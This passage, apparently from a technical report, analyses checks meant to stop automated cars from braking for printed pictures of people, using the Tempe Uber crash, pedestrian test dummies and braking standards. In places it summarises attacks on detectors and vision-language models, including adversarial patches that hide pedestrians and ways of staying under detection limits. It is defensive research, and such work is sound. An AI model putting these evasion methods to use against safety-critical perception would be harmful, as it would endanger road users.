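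The boat checks differ from PercepGuard in two ways that matter for cars. First, radar measures movement independently of the camera, whereas PercepGuard takes both class and movement from the same camera, so an attack on the camera can falsify both. Second, the boat checks are plain limits that anyone can read. One flags pleasure craft faster than 21.9 knots, and the other flags those that approach the protected site at more than 10.9 knots. Reifschneider derived the limits from the movements of ordinary boats, aiming for a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

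No recordings of real attacks are public, so the study took the tracks of ordinary boats from a week of American transponder data and replaced the last part of each with a simulated attack run toward the site. When boats disguised as pleasure craft headed straight for the site at 15 to 20 knots from within four nautical miles, the closing-speed limit flagged 94 to 95 percent of them. The ordinary speed limit flagged only about 12 percent, because many real pleasure craft go that fast.

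The simple limits did better than the learned models of boat movement in the same test. The best of those flagged about 80 percent of the direct runs, and the others flagged less than 15 percent. This is encouraging for hand-written checks, provided engineers measure the right quantity. A boat's speed towards the site was far more informative than its speed through the water.

An attacker who knows the limits can stay below them. Boats that travelled at 20 knots but steered 60 degrees away from the direct line closed in at only 10.1 knots, and the two checks together flagged 27 percent of them. When such boats started twelve nautical miles out, the checks flagged only one of 30, but the detour lengthened the approach to 70 minutes.

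The two checks together flagged 4.9 percent of ordinary boats overall. The false alarm rate was highest for pleasure craft, at 12.3 percent, and this is the class an attacker would most likely imitate. On a street, the equivalent would be runners and people on scooters. False alarms would also be more dangerous there, because a false alarm at a port makes someone take a second look at a boat, while a veto in a car discards the detection of a real person.

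Comparing appearance with movement added little in this study. When Reifschneider replaced the limits for pleasure craft with a single limit for all boats, detection of the direct runs fell by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from having any limit on closing speed. The port's checks also use two to ten minutes of movement, which is much more time than a car has.

### A speed limit for pedestrians

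The simplest equivalent for cars is a limit on how fast a pedestrian can move. The numbers below are calculated for the camera in the bus example, recording 30 frames a second.

If a bus drives across the view 15 m away at 30 km/h, a man printed on its side moves 18.5 pixels per frame. A real man walking at 1.4 m/s at the same distance moves about 3. After a tenth of a second the print has moved 56 pixels and the walker 9, so the check can tell them apart even if the bounding box jitters. It can therefore reject a picture on a bus that crosses the car's path at speed quickly and with little computation.

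Telling a print from a real person takes longer when the car is driving behind the bus. Suppose both vehicles are doing 30 km/h, with a life-size print on the back of the bus 15 m ahead. The print stays 117 pixels tall, whereas the box around a man standing in the road at that distance would grow as the car approached. If each box height is off by about 5 pixels, the difference between two heights is off by about 7 pixels. After 0.1 seconds the man's box has grown by only 7 pixels, no more than the error. After 0.3 seconds it has grown by 23 pixels, and the system can tell the two apart.

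It is hard to choose a speed limit that rejects pictures on buses but accepts people who are running. A limit of 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h) rejects the pictures on most moving buses, but also rejects a woman running for the bus. A limit of 7 metres per second accepts nearly all runners, but also every picture on a bus travelling below 25 km/h, and buses in dense city traffic spend much of their time below that speed.

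No speed threshold can rule out an advertisement on a stopped bus, because it is as still as a person waiting at the kerb. If the bus pulls away at 1 metre per second squared, it stays within walking speed for more than a second. The check is therefore weakest at bus stops, where real passengers also step into the road.

Errors in distance cause errors in speed. If the system infers distance from the feet, as in the size check, a man whose legs are hidden behind a parked car can seem to be 37.5 m away when he is at 15 m. The system then overestimates his speed across the image by a factor of 2.5, so a normal walk of 1.4 metres per second appears to be 3.5 metres per second. He therefore fails the check at the lower speed limit just as he is about to step out.

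### Looking for steps

A gait test checks whether the figure's legs swing like a walker's. A figure printed on a bus fails, whether or not the bus is moving, because its legs are fixed. From the side at 15 m, a 0.7 m step spans 47 pixels, so the movement is easy to detect. It is much harder to see when someone walks straight towards the car, since the legs then swing mostly along the line of sight. A long coat or a pushchair can also hide it.

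*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest published system. It locates body parts such as the head, torso and limbs in each frame and requires every tracked person to match one set of parts. An LSTM then checks whether the parts move as they should over time. The system is mainly designed to detect attacks that shift a tracker's box away from the real object. On driving footage, it raised false alarms in 1.78 percent of cases.

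Muller and colleagues state that VOGUES cannot detect fake objects added to a scene, because these can also look real to a human observer. A picture of an actor printed on a bus shows a full set of body parts, so it would probably pass too. The component that tracks movement could in principle reject the picture because the actor never takes a step, but it would then also have to reject every real pedestrian who is standing still.

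The table shows the results of applying a speed limit of 3 metres per second and a gait test to several pictures and people. The speeds are assumed.

| Figure | Speed | Speed limit | Visible steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print on a bus at 30 km/h | 8.3 m/s | fails | no |
| Print on a bus in crawling traffic | 1.4 m/s | passes | no |
| Print on a stopped bus | 0 | passes | no |
| Video of a walker on a fixed screen | 0 to 1.4 m/s | passes | yes |
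| Person waiting at the kerb | 0 | passes | no |
| Wheelchair user | 1.4 m/s | passes | no |
| Person on an electric scooter | 5.6 m/s | fails | no |
| Runner | 4 m/s | fails | yes |

The two tests give the same results for the print on a stopped bus and the person at the kerb, for the print in crawling traffic and the wheelchair user, and for the print on the fast bus and the scooter rider. A rule based only on these two tests therefore cannot reject those prints without also rejecting those people. The figure on the video screen passes both tests, even though it is also a picture.

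A stricter test could compare a figure's steps with the distance it covers. Someone who takes two 0.7-metre steps per second should move at 1.4 metres per second, so a figure that walks on the spot in a video would fail. But if the advertiser filmed the walker with a fixed camera, the figure would cross the screen at the right speed and pass the test until it reached the edge. The test would also reject a real person dancing at the roadside or riding a skateboard.

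Separate classes for pedestrians and riders could help with scooters and wheelchairs. EuroCity Persons labels the people using them as riders and records the type of vehicle, so a system trained on these labels could give riders a higher speed limit and skip the gait test. But the detectors in that study often marked riders as pedestrians. The system would then apply the walking rules to someone on a scooter and discard the detection.

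Visible steps are more useful as evidence for a real person than missing steps are as evidence against one. A system could use visible steps to keep a detection that another check has marked as doubtful. It would then reject fewer real walkers by mistake, but it would also keep some videos of people walking.

### Half a second at 50 km/h

People take about two steps a second, so a gait test needs at least half a second to detect one step and a full second to detect movement in both legs. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 m in half a second, which is nearly all of the 8 m it has to spare when a figure appears 20 m ahead.

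If the figure is closer, waiting for a motion check can cause a collision. Suppose a woman steps out 15 m ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. If the car brakes at once at 8 m/s², it stops about 3 m short of her. If it waits half a second for the check, it has only 8 m left to brake and hits her at about 29 km/h, even if the check correctly finds that she is real.

Some people come into view only half a second before the car must brake, which is too short for a gait test to produce a result. If the system counts a missing result as a failure, it will ignore people who step out from behind parked vehicles, but if it counts it as a pass, it will brake for any poster that comes into view late, for instance when a lorry in front of it moves away.

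A slower vehicle covers less distance while it watches a figure walk. A shuttle travelling at 20 km/h covers 5.6 m in a second and needs about 2 m to stop. It could watch a figure 15 m ahead for a complete cycle of steps, which takes about a second, and still stop more than 7 m short.

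## Context rules and the fatal crash in Tempe

Context rules check what surrounds a figure, which takes only a single image, so they avoid the delay of motion checks. Two such rules are easy to write. A containment rule discards a figure that lies inside the outline of a bus or billboard. A location rule discards or discounts figures outside the places where pedestrians are expected, such as pavements and crossings.

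### A box inside a box

The positions below are for the camera in the bus example, in pixels from the point straight ahead on the horizon, with positive numbers to the right and upwards. The bus, again across the road 15 m away, is 12 m long and 3 m tall. Its box runs from −400 to 400 horizontally and from −100 to 100 vertically. The rule calculates how much of a figure's box lies within it:

containment = area of the figure's box inside the bus's box ÷ total area of the figure's box

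All the figures in the table are near the middle of the bus, so only the bottom and top edges of their boxes matter.

| Figure | Distance | Bottom edge | Top edge | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed actor, shoes 0.5 m above the road | 15 m | −67 | 50 | 100 percent |
| Passenger at a window, visible from 1.4 to 2.1 m above the road | 15.5 m | −6 | 39 | 100 percent |
| Child 1.2 m tall, crossing in front of the bus | 13 m | −115 | −23 | 83 percent |
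| The same child with her lowest 0.3 m hidden | 13 m | −92 | −23 | 100 percent |
| Man with his back against the bus | 14.7 m | −102 | 17 | 98 percent |

On a flat road, anyone standing between the car and the side of the bus has feet lower in the image than the bus's wheels. A rule that discards a person only if their box is 100 percent inside the bus's box therefore keeps the child, as long as her box includes her feet. If a low barrier hides her feet, her box lies wholly inside the bus's box, like the actor's.

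A limit of 100 percent would also be hard to use, because boxes are often a few pixels off and the rule would keep missing a print near the bottom of the bus. A limit of 95 percent fixes this but discards the child whenever she is within 0.6 m of the bus, and a limit of 80 percent discards her within 2.4 m.

Even the strict rule can fail if the bus stands at an angle, because the nearest corner of the bus then sets the bottom edge of its whole box. With that corner 12 m away, the edge is at −125, and the child's box is wholly inside the bus's box although she is about 2 m in front of the metal behind her. Tracing the exact outline of the bus instead of drawing a box would put her feet outside it again, but only if they are visible.

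The rule should therefore use depth, and discard a figure only if it is inside the bus's outline and at the same distance as the bus. The gap between a pedestrian and the bus is much easier to measure than the relief of a body, because the child is 2 m in front of the bus and the stereo camera in the earlier example has an error of only 0.19 m at 15 m. The man leaning against the bus is still a problem, as he was for the flatness check.

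The rule could either keep or discard the passenger, because he sits just behind glass, where stereo measurements are unreliable. Discarding him does little harm while the doors are closed. But if the rule discards him before tracking, the tracker will have no history of him when he steps off the bus.

### Where a map expects people

To apply a location rule, the software works out where a figure's feet meet the ground and looks up that point on a map. A strict version discards anyone outside the pavements and crossings. A milder version keeps the detection but assumes that the person will not cross there. This can still delay braking, because the car brakes for predicted conflicts. If the software never predicts that a woman will walk into the lane, the car won't brake for her until she is in it.

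The rule also keeps some pictures and removes some real people. It accepts a poster in a bus shelter because the poster appears on the pavement, which the map marks as a likely place for people. It rejects a man changing a tyre in the road, even though the car has to avoid him.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

On that evening, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) names her as Elaine Herzberg, 49. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

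The crash involved a real pedestrian, Herzberg, and no depictions of people. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The case is relevant because the software contained an assumption about where pedestrians cross and a measure against false alarms, and both made the car less likely to avoid her.

The car was a Volvo XC90 with a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was travelling at about 72 km/h, the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting. The nearest crossing was 116 m further on.

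The software predicted an object's path from its class and tracking history. It used the class to assign a likely goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along that lane. The software worked out the object's movement from its earlier positions, which were stored in the tracking history. Whenever the class changed, however, the software stopped using those positions and treated the object as new. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and predicted that they would stay where they were.

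NTSB investigators reconstructed what the software made of Herzberg from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
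| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software kept predicting that Herzberg would stand still or travel along a lane, but she was walking across the lanes. In the three seconds between the first detection and the first "bicycle" label, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 4.2 metres, about the width of one of these lanes. Software that kept her earlier positions should have easily detected this sideways movement, however it classified her.

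The software also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that a person would cross based on their movement, but only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg. One passage of the report seems to attribute this failure to the lack of a crosswalk, but the report's analysis treats the misclassifications and the missing goal as separate faults. So it is unclear whether Herzberg's location affected how the software classified her, but it did affect what the software could predict.

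The assumption must have looked reasonable on most days. According to the NTSB, Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the stretch had no recorded pedestrian injuries in ten years. Four signs on the central reservation told people not to cross. But the reservation also had a brick pattern that looked like a path, and Uber's test drivers routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. A location rule that is right almost all the time can still fail in the cases that matter most. The day after the crash, the University of York quoted McDermid making a similar point, that a driverless car should monitor pedestrians even when they are not using marked crossings.

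### One second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognised that it was about to hit something. It then held back the brakes for one second.

Uber called this pause "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During the pause, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The human operator could take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the pause because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car carry out extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

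After the one-second delay, the software would brake at up to its limit if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and plan only a gradual slowdown. It would not brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

The pause was probably not the most harmful of these faults. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that the car was about 22 m from Herzberg when the pause began. If it had braked immediately, within its own limit on how fast braking could build up, it would still have hit her at 50 to 55 km/h. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m without exceeding either braking limit. A correct prediction at that moment would have prevented the crash without triggering the pause.

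Even a small delay added by a hand-written check can be disastrous if the system recognises people late, though the same delay can be harmless if it recognises them early. Engineers who add a pause to avoid false alarms therefore need to know how much time is left after the earlier stages.

### The other causes

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She failed to do so because her personal phone, which was streaming a television show, had distracted her throughout the trip. She had been looking down for about five seconds and looked up only about one second before impact. According to the investigators, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

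The board also held that Uber had made such a failure more likely. The company had reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier and rarely reviewed the videos of its operators. It had assessed the risks of its system poorly and done too little about people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed, as did Herzberg's decision to cross there, which the board considered possibly due to the effects of drugs.

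Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its braking system on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic. But tests by others also showed the Volvo system could brake for a crossing pedestrian.

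After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the pause, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and let the car brake hard even when it could no longer avoid a collision. In Uber's own simulation, the new software classified Herzberg correctly at 88 m and stopped the car in time. Uber made several changes at once, so the simulation does not show how much each one helped.

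The company also told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased without the pause. That is encouraging, but Uber was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 40 km/h. Cars have more time to correct a mistake at that speed, so the result may not hold at 72 km/h.

### Learning which objects belong together

Engineers can avoid writing location rules by letting a network learn which objects usually appear together. GhostBusters' context network does this for road signs. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, built a more general version for the Faster R-CNN detector. They designed it to catch attacks in which someone alters part of an image so that the detector misclassifies it.

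Their system starts with the boxes the detector proposes. For each box, a network learns how the contents relate to other boxes on the same object, other objects, the background, and the whole scene. These relations and the appearance of the box's contents form a "context profile".

For each class, the researchers then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained only on normal profiles of speed-limit signs reconstructs those profiles well and others badly. If an attacker makes the detector mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, the pedestrian crossing and other features of the junction don't fit a speed-limit sign's normal profile, so the reconstruction error is large and the system raises an alarm.

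Li and colleagues used the ROC-AUC to measure how well the alarm separated altered regions from normal ones. The ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered region gets a higher error than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across two collections of everyday photographs and six kinds of attack, the values ranged from 0.87 to 0.99. The lowest were for digital attacks that made the detector report an object where there was none, which is the mistake most similar to taking a poster for a person.

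A test on 1,000 altered stop signs shows what this means at low false-alarm rates:

| Normal regions wrongly flagged | Altered signs caught, full system | Altered signs caught without the explicit relations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 54 percent | 33 percent |
| 1 percent | 74 percent | 64 percent |
| 5 percent | 89 percent | 83 percent |

Learned relations helped most where false alarms had to be rare. If the 0.1 percent setting worked equally well on the earlier example of 1,000 real pedestrians and 20 depictions, it would reject about 11 pictures and one real person, a far better ratio than PercepGuard's. But if missing one pedestrian is as bad as a hundred needless stops, as assumed earlier, rejecting 11 pictures justifies rejecting only about one real person in 9,000. The check would still reject real people about nine times too often.

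The method may work less well on an ordinary photograph of an actor on the side of a bus, however. The attacks left traces in the pixels, which even the version without explicit relations could use. An ordinary photograph has no such traces, and both people and buses are common in street scenes, so the system would have to recognise that this particular man is a picture on the bus. The study gives some hope, because falsely detected objects were easier to catch the more they overlapped a real one. But a real child in front of a bus also overlaps it, and the study did not test such cases.

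A system that uses learned context can also wrongly flag a real person. In one published example, an attack made the detector misclassify a horse, and the system then flagged the person beside it because the surroundings no longer seemed to fit. Li and colleagues say this rarely happened. On a street, an error about one object could cause the system to flag a real pedestrian nearby.

The defence is also vulnerable to attackers who know about it. In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) fooled the context check and the detector together, with success rates above 80 percent in most cases.

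### Asking a model whether the person is real

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. Because it has been trained on a wide range of pictures and texts, it may account for advertisements on buses without an engineer having to write a rule for them. It could check whether what the detector found is a person or a picture of one.

No one appears to have published a test that asks such a model this question about pedestrians in street scenes and counts both the pictures it catches and the real people it rejects. The closest measurements concern road signs. Researchers call a stop sign on a billboard a semantic anomaly, a combination of familiar objects that changes their meaning.

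In early work, the models answered from written descriptions of the scene. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a language model that identified a stop sign as an image on a billboard in one case, but in another classified such a sign as normal because a vehicle "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs". Its answers also depended on the order of the objects in the description.

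Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, gave images from a driving simulator directly to GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. They counted how many frames with an anomaly it flagged and how many normal frames it flagged by mistake:

| Scenes | Anomalies caught | Normal frames flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs on billboards | 12 percent | 3 percent |
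| Traffic lights on trucks | 30 percent | 6 percent |
| Objects that don't belong on a road, such as a robot | 62 percent | 8 percent |

GPT-4o did much better on strange objects than on familiar ones in the wrong place, and a person pictured in a bus advertisement belongs to the second group. If its rates were the same as for stop signs, it would reject 30 of 1,000 real pedestrians and two or three of 20 depictions. This comparison is rough because the test judged whole frames, not individual figures.

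The researchers used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, gave it only a few examples of anomalies, and showed it simulated images that differ from the photographs it had learned from. For these reasons, newer models may do much better on real footage, but that needs measuring.

Such large models are also too slow to help with a figure that has just come into view. Ronecker and colleagues put their response time at several seconds, and in three seconds a car at 50 km/h covers twice the distance it needs to stop.

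A faster method compares each new image with stored images from normal drives. A network turns both into embeddings, and the software raises an alarm if nothing in the store is similar enough. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) uses such a detector, followed by a slower language model that assesses what the anomaly means for safety. But similarity checks are poor at detecting pictures within a scene. The best version that Ronecker and colleagues tried caught 17 percent of the billboard stop signs and flagged 11 percent of normal frames. Billboards and stop signs both appear in normal scenes, so neither looks new, and the same is true of buses and people.

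One study does include a picture of people. Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, collected 12 real scenes that can mislead driving software, including a car whose rear carried a large advertisement showing cyclists. They ran each scene through a detector that takes written search phrases, then gave its output to a language model as text.

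The researchers' phrases for this detector included "rear of a vehicle with an advertisement depicting cyclists riding on a road". If the detector matched that phrase, the language model only had to read that the cyclists were in an advertisement. The comparison of models was qualitative, so it gives no error rate for real cyclists. The list of phrases is in effect a set of hand-written context rules, and someone has to add a phrase for each new kind of picture.

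Vision-language models also make mistakes about people and vehicles that are plainly there. *VERDI* (2025) reproduces a response to a scene with a bus from OpenEMMA, a driving system built on such a model. The response states that no other cars or pedestrians are visible, then mentions several road users to watch out for. *VERDI* attributes such errors largely to weak spatial reasoning. A judge would need sound spatial reasoning to tell a child in front of a bus from an actor printed on it.

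A poster could even make the model judging the scene miss a real person. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) describes a scenario in which a specially designed image on a bus shelter prevents a model from detecting a pedestrian on a crossing. Ordinary advertisements are not designed to do this, but the scenario shows how an attacker could mislead a model that uses the whole scene by placing an image in it.

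*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) recommends testing these models against known correct answers before using them in cars as assistants or judges. Its experiments cover ordinary traffic objects and leave unusual ones to later work. A useful test for pictures of people would have to include passengers in doorways, people waiting in front of posters and children crossing in front of buses, because a context check is most likely to reject them.

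## Test dummies that a car must treat as people

Tests of automatic emergency braking use dummies because the car may not stop, which would endanger a real pedestrian. The dummies look like people to a camera, so they count as depictions here. A car that recognised every depiction and drove on would hit the dummy in every pedestrian test. Any check that separates real people from depictions must therefore treat dummies as people.

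The same conflict arises in training. CityPersons left mannequins out of the negative examples. If a carmaker instead labelled mannequins as background, or put them in a separate depiction class, the network could learn to ignore the test dummies it must detect on the track.

### What the dummies imitate

The international specification for these dummies is ISO 19206-2, published as ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018). The keywords on a distributor's page, iTeh Standards' *ISO 19206-2:2018*, include radar cross section (how strongly an object reflects radar), thermal signature and lidar. American regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, define the adult dummy as a device that simulates a pedestrian's appearance and radar cross section. There is also a child version.

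Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, also uses an adult dummy and a child dummy. In an early version of its *AEB VRU Test Protocol* ("VRU" stands for vulnerable road users), the child dummy runs out from behind an obstruction on the near side. If the car doesn't brake, the middle of its front hits the dummy. Newer protocols have replaced this one.

Unlike a poster, a dummy thus has to register as a person on several sensors at once. Its radar echo should be about as weak as a person's, so a rule that discarded every figure with a weak echo would discard the dummy along with real people.

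### The American pedestrian tests

The most detailed public requirements are in the US braking standard, FMVSS 127, which eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* gives in full. The standard requires pedestrian braking to work at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. In the tests, the car must warn the driver and brake by itself without touching the dummy:

| Dummy | Dummy's speed | Car's speed | Light |
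|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right | 5 km/h | 10 to 60 km/h | day and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left | 8 km/h | 10 to 60 km/h | day |
| Child crossing from behind two parked cars | 5 km/h | 10 to 50 km/h | day |
| Adult standing with its back to the car | 0 | 10 to 55 km/h | day and dark |
| Adult walking ahead of the car in the same direction | 5 km/h | 10 to 65 km/h | day and dark |

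"Dark" means at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon, and testers run the dark tests with both low and high beams. The dummy's legs start and stop moving with its platform, while the standing dummy's legs stay still.

These details determine which checks a carmaker could use as a veto:

| Check | Walking dummy | Standing dummy |
|---|---|---|
| Size and ground contact | passes | passes |
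| Flatness | passes | passes |
| Speed limit of 3 m/s | passes | passes |
| Visible steps | passes | fails |
| Visible face | in profile or not at all | fails |
| Location rule that expects people only at crossings | fails | fails |
| Body heat | depends on the dummy | depends on the dummy |

The dummy passes the geometric checks, as a shop mannequin does. It also passes the check on maximum speed, since even the faster adult dummy moves at 2.2 metres per second.

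A check that rejects figures because they aren't walking would fail with the standing dummy. At 55 km/h, the test begins about 61 m from the dummy, and braking at 8 metres per second squared takes about 15 m. This leaves three seconds before the car must brake. In that time the check would detect no steps, so it could reject the dummy and cause the car to hit it.

A face check would do no better. The dummy has its back to the car when it stands or walks ahead, and shows its profile when it crosses. Skin texture is too fine to see anyway. To the camera in the bus example, a face 15 cm across is only ten pixels wide at 15 m.

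Body heat is an unreliable way to tell a dummy from a person. Thermal signature is among the keywords for ISO 19206-2, so an engineer cannot assume that a dummy is cold. Heat is also a poor sign of life in hot weather, and the American tests can take place at up to 40 °C, when the air is warmer than a person's skin.

In the dark tests, a lighting check such as the one in GhostBusters might wrongly reject a dummy lit by high beams.

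The location rule fails because the road has no pedestrian crossing, so a car that discards pedestrians away from crossings would drive into the dummy. The standard allows no markings within 2 m of the car's path except at most two lane lines. Uber's software in the Tempe crash might still have passed, despite its assumption about crosswalks, because a dummy without a bicycle is easier to classify consistently than Elaine Herzberg with her bicycle.

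### The child behind the parked cars

The test with the hidden child leaves very little time for any check. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the original description of this test. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American regulator of vehicle safety.)

The parked cars can be as close as 2.2 m to the line that the middle of the test car follows, and the child crosses 1 m beyond them. With the parked cars that close, the child first comes into a camera's view about 2.3 m from the line. At 5 km/h, the child reaches the line 1.65 seconds later. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 23 m in that time.

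If the brakes take half a second to act and then slow the car at 7 metres per second squared, as in the earlier stereo example, the car needs about 21 m to stop. That leaves 2 m, or about 0.15 seconds, for detecting the child and running any checks. If the car waited half a second for a gait test, it would hit the dummy at about 29 km/h. A car that brakes harder has more time, but checks that need only a frame or two still suit the test better.

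### What a faulty check could get away with

The pedestrian tests would expose a check that always discards people who stand still, but many other harmful checks would pass. The test track is dry and has a steady slope of at most 1 percent, so the ground-plane assumption nearly always holds. No vehicle or other object may stand within 7.4 m of the car's path unless the test calls for it. No test places a dummy in front of a bus, leaning against one or stepping out of its door. A containment rule that discards children in front of buses could therefore pass every test.

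The number of tests is also too small to measure a low error rate. The American standard has 12 combinations of movement, impact point and lighting. If a check wrongly discarded one real person in 20, and its errors were independent, the car would have a 54 percent chance of passing all 12 combinations when each was run once. Twelve runs without an error only rule out error rates above about 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Testers can repeat the runs at different speeds, but they would need thousands of varied encounters to show an error rate near the limit of one in 5,300 from the earlier example.

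### Tests for needless braking

FMVSS 127 has two tests for false activation, meaning braking without a reason. Neither uses a picture of a person.

In one test, the car drives over a 2.4 m by 3.7 m steel plate of the kind that covers holes during roadworks. In the other, it drives between two parked cars that are 4.5 m apart. The plate mainly tests radar, because metal reflects radar strongly, and the gap tests whether the car can tell objects beside its path from objects in it. Testers run both by day, at 80 km/h, with and without the driver braking.

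The standard doesn't require pedestrian braking at that speed. A carmaker could switch the function off above 73 km/h, and the false-activation tests would then not measure how it behaves on a city street.

The tests also allow mild braking. The car fails only if its system adds at least 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to the driver's braking. The Tesla's slowdown from 18 to 14 mph for a projected pedestrian would have stayed below that limit if it took more than about three quarters of a second.

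Testers could easily add a depiction to the second test by putting a life-size print on one of the parked cars and driving past at 50 km/h. The car would have to pass the print without braking hard and still stop for the dummy in the other tests. The Department of Transportation's 2023 proposal for the standard discussed alternatives to the false-activation requirements, but the final standard includes only the plate and gap tests.

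### The UN regulation

Many countries outside the United States use UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in passenger cars and light vans. The first version, *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), took effect on 22 January 2020. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024), the Spanish text in the EU's Official Journal, includes amendments up to September 2023. Tougher pedestrian requirements were due to take effect in stages from May 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations.

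The regulation has its own list of false-reaction scenarios, in which the car should not brake. Japan objected that the original list came from a regulation for heavy vehicles on highways, and that nobody had verified that it suited light vehicles in cities. That list was probably not written with bus advertisements in mind. Japan also questioned a ban on collision warnings when no collision is imminent. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* records a revision of the scenarios that took effect on 30 September 2021.

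India's national standard, AISC's *Approval of vehicles with regard to the Advanced Emergency Braking System (AEBS)* (2026), follows the UN regulation and also has an appendix of false-reaction scenarios. The standard's stated aim is to avoid an impact with a pedestrian or make it less severe. The American tests are stricter on this point, because any contact with the dummy is a failure.

### The dispute over the American deadline

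The American standard is not yet binding. NHTSA adopted it in May 2024 and gave most manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply. Carmakers petitioned for changes, got only minor ones, and went to court in January 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The court put the case on hold in February while the new administration reviewed the standard.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The public still had 60 days to comment, so the extension was not settled, despite the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency said that cars from the 2025 model year had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New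 Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a campaign group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users.

Needless braking is part of the dispute. The carmakers' association argues that the current standard would make cars brake unpredictably, according to *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report on Boursorama. The argument is plausible, because a car that must never touch the dummy has to start braking earlier, when it has less evidence that the hazard is real. But the association has an interest in a weaker standard, and its claim is a prediction rather than a measured result.

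NHTSA has asked for data on false braking and its risks. The data could show how often depictions of people cause it, if manufacturers record what the car braked for. The known triggers are often much simpler. Truck drivers have reported that their trucks braked for the shadows of overpasses and for guardrails on bends, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. The agency has been investigating false braking in some Freightliner trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints.

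### Needless braking without a fault

A car can brake for a printed picture of an actor even when its camera works and its software runs as its programmers intended. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers such hazards, which come from the limits of a function rather than from a defective part. Engineers call the subject "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

Under this standard, a manufacturer looks for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose such a limit, such as a life-size print of a person on the back of a bus. The manufacturer then considers what harm could follow, how severe it could be and whether people could prevent it. Here the main danger is a rear-end collision, which is worse on a fast road with close traffic than beside a bus stop at 20 km/h. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer changes the function or restricts its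 use, and tests the result. It also has to search for triggers nobody has thought of yet, and keep monitoring the cars after it sells them.

The aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, so a manufacturer could accept that its cars sometimes brake needlessly for a poster if it can show that this rarely causes harm.

A veto also changes the function, so the manufacturer has to analyse it in the same way. The triggering conditions for a veto are real people who resemble pictures, such as a man with his back against a bus or a child whose feet are hidden by a barrier. The dummy tests don't include these cases, so a pass is little evidence of how the car would handle them.

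### Something solid in the car's path

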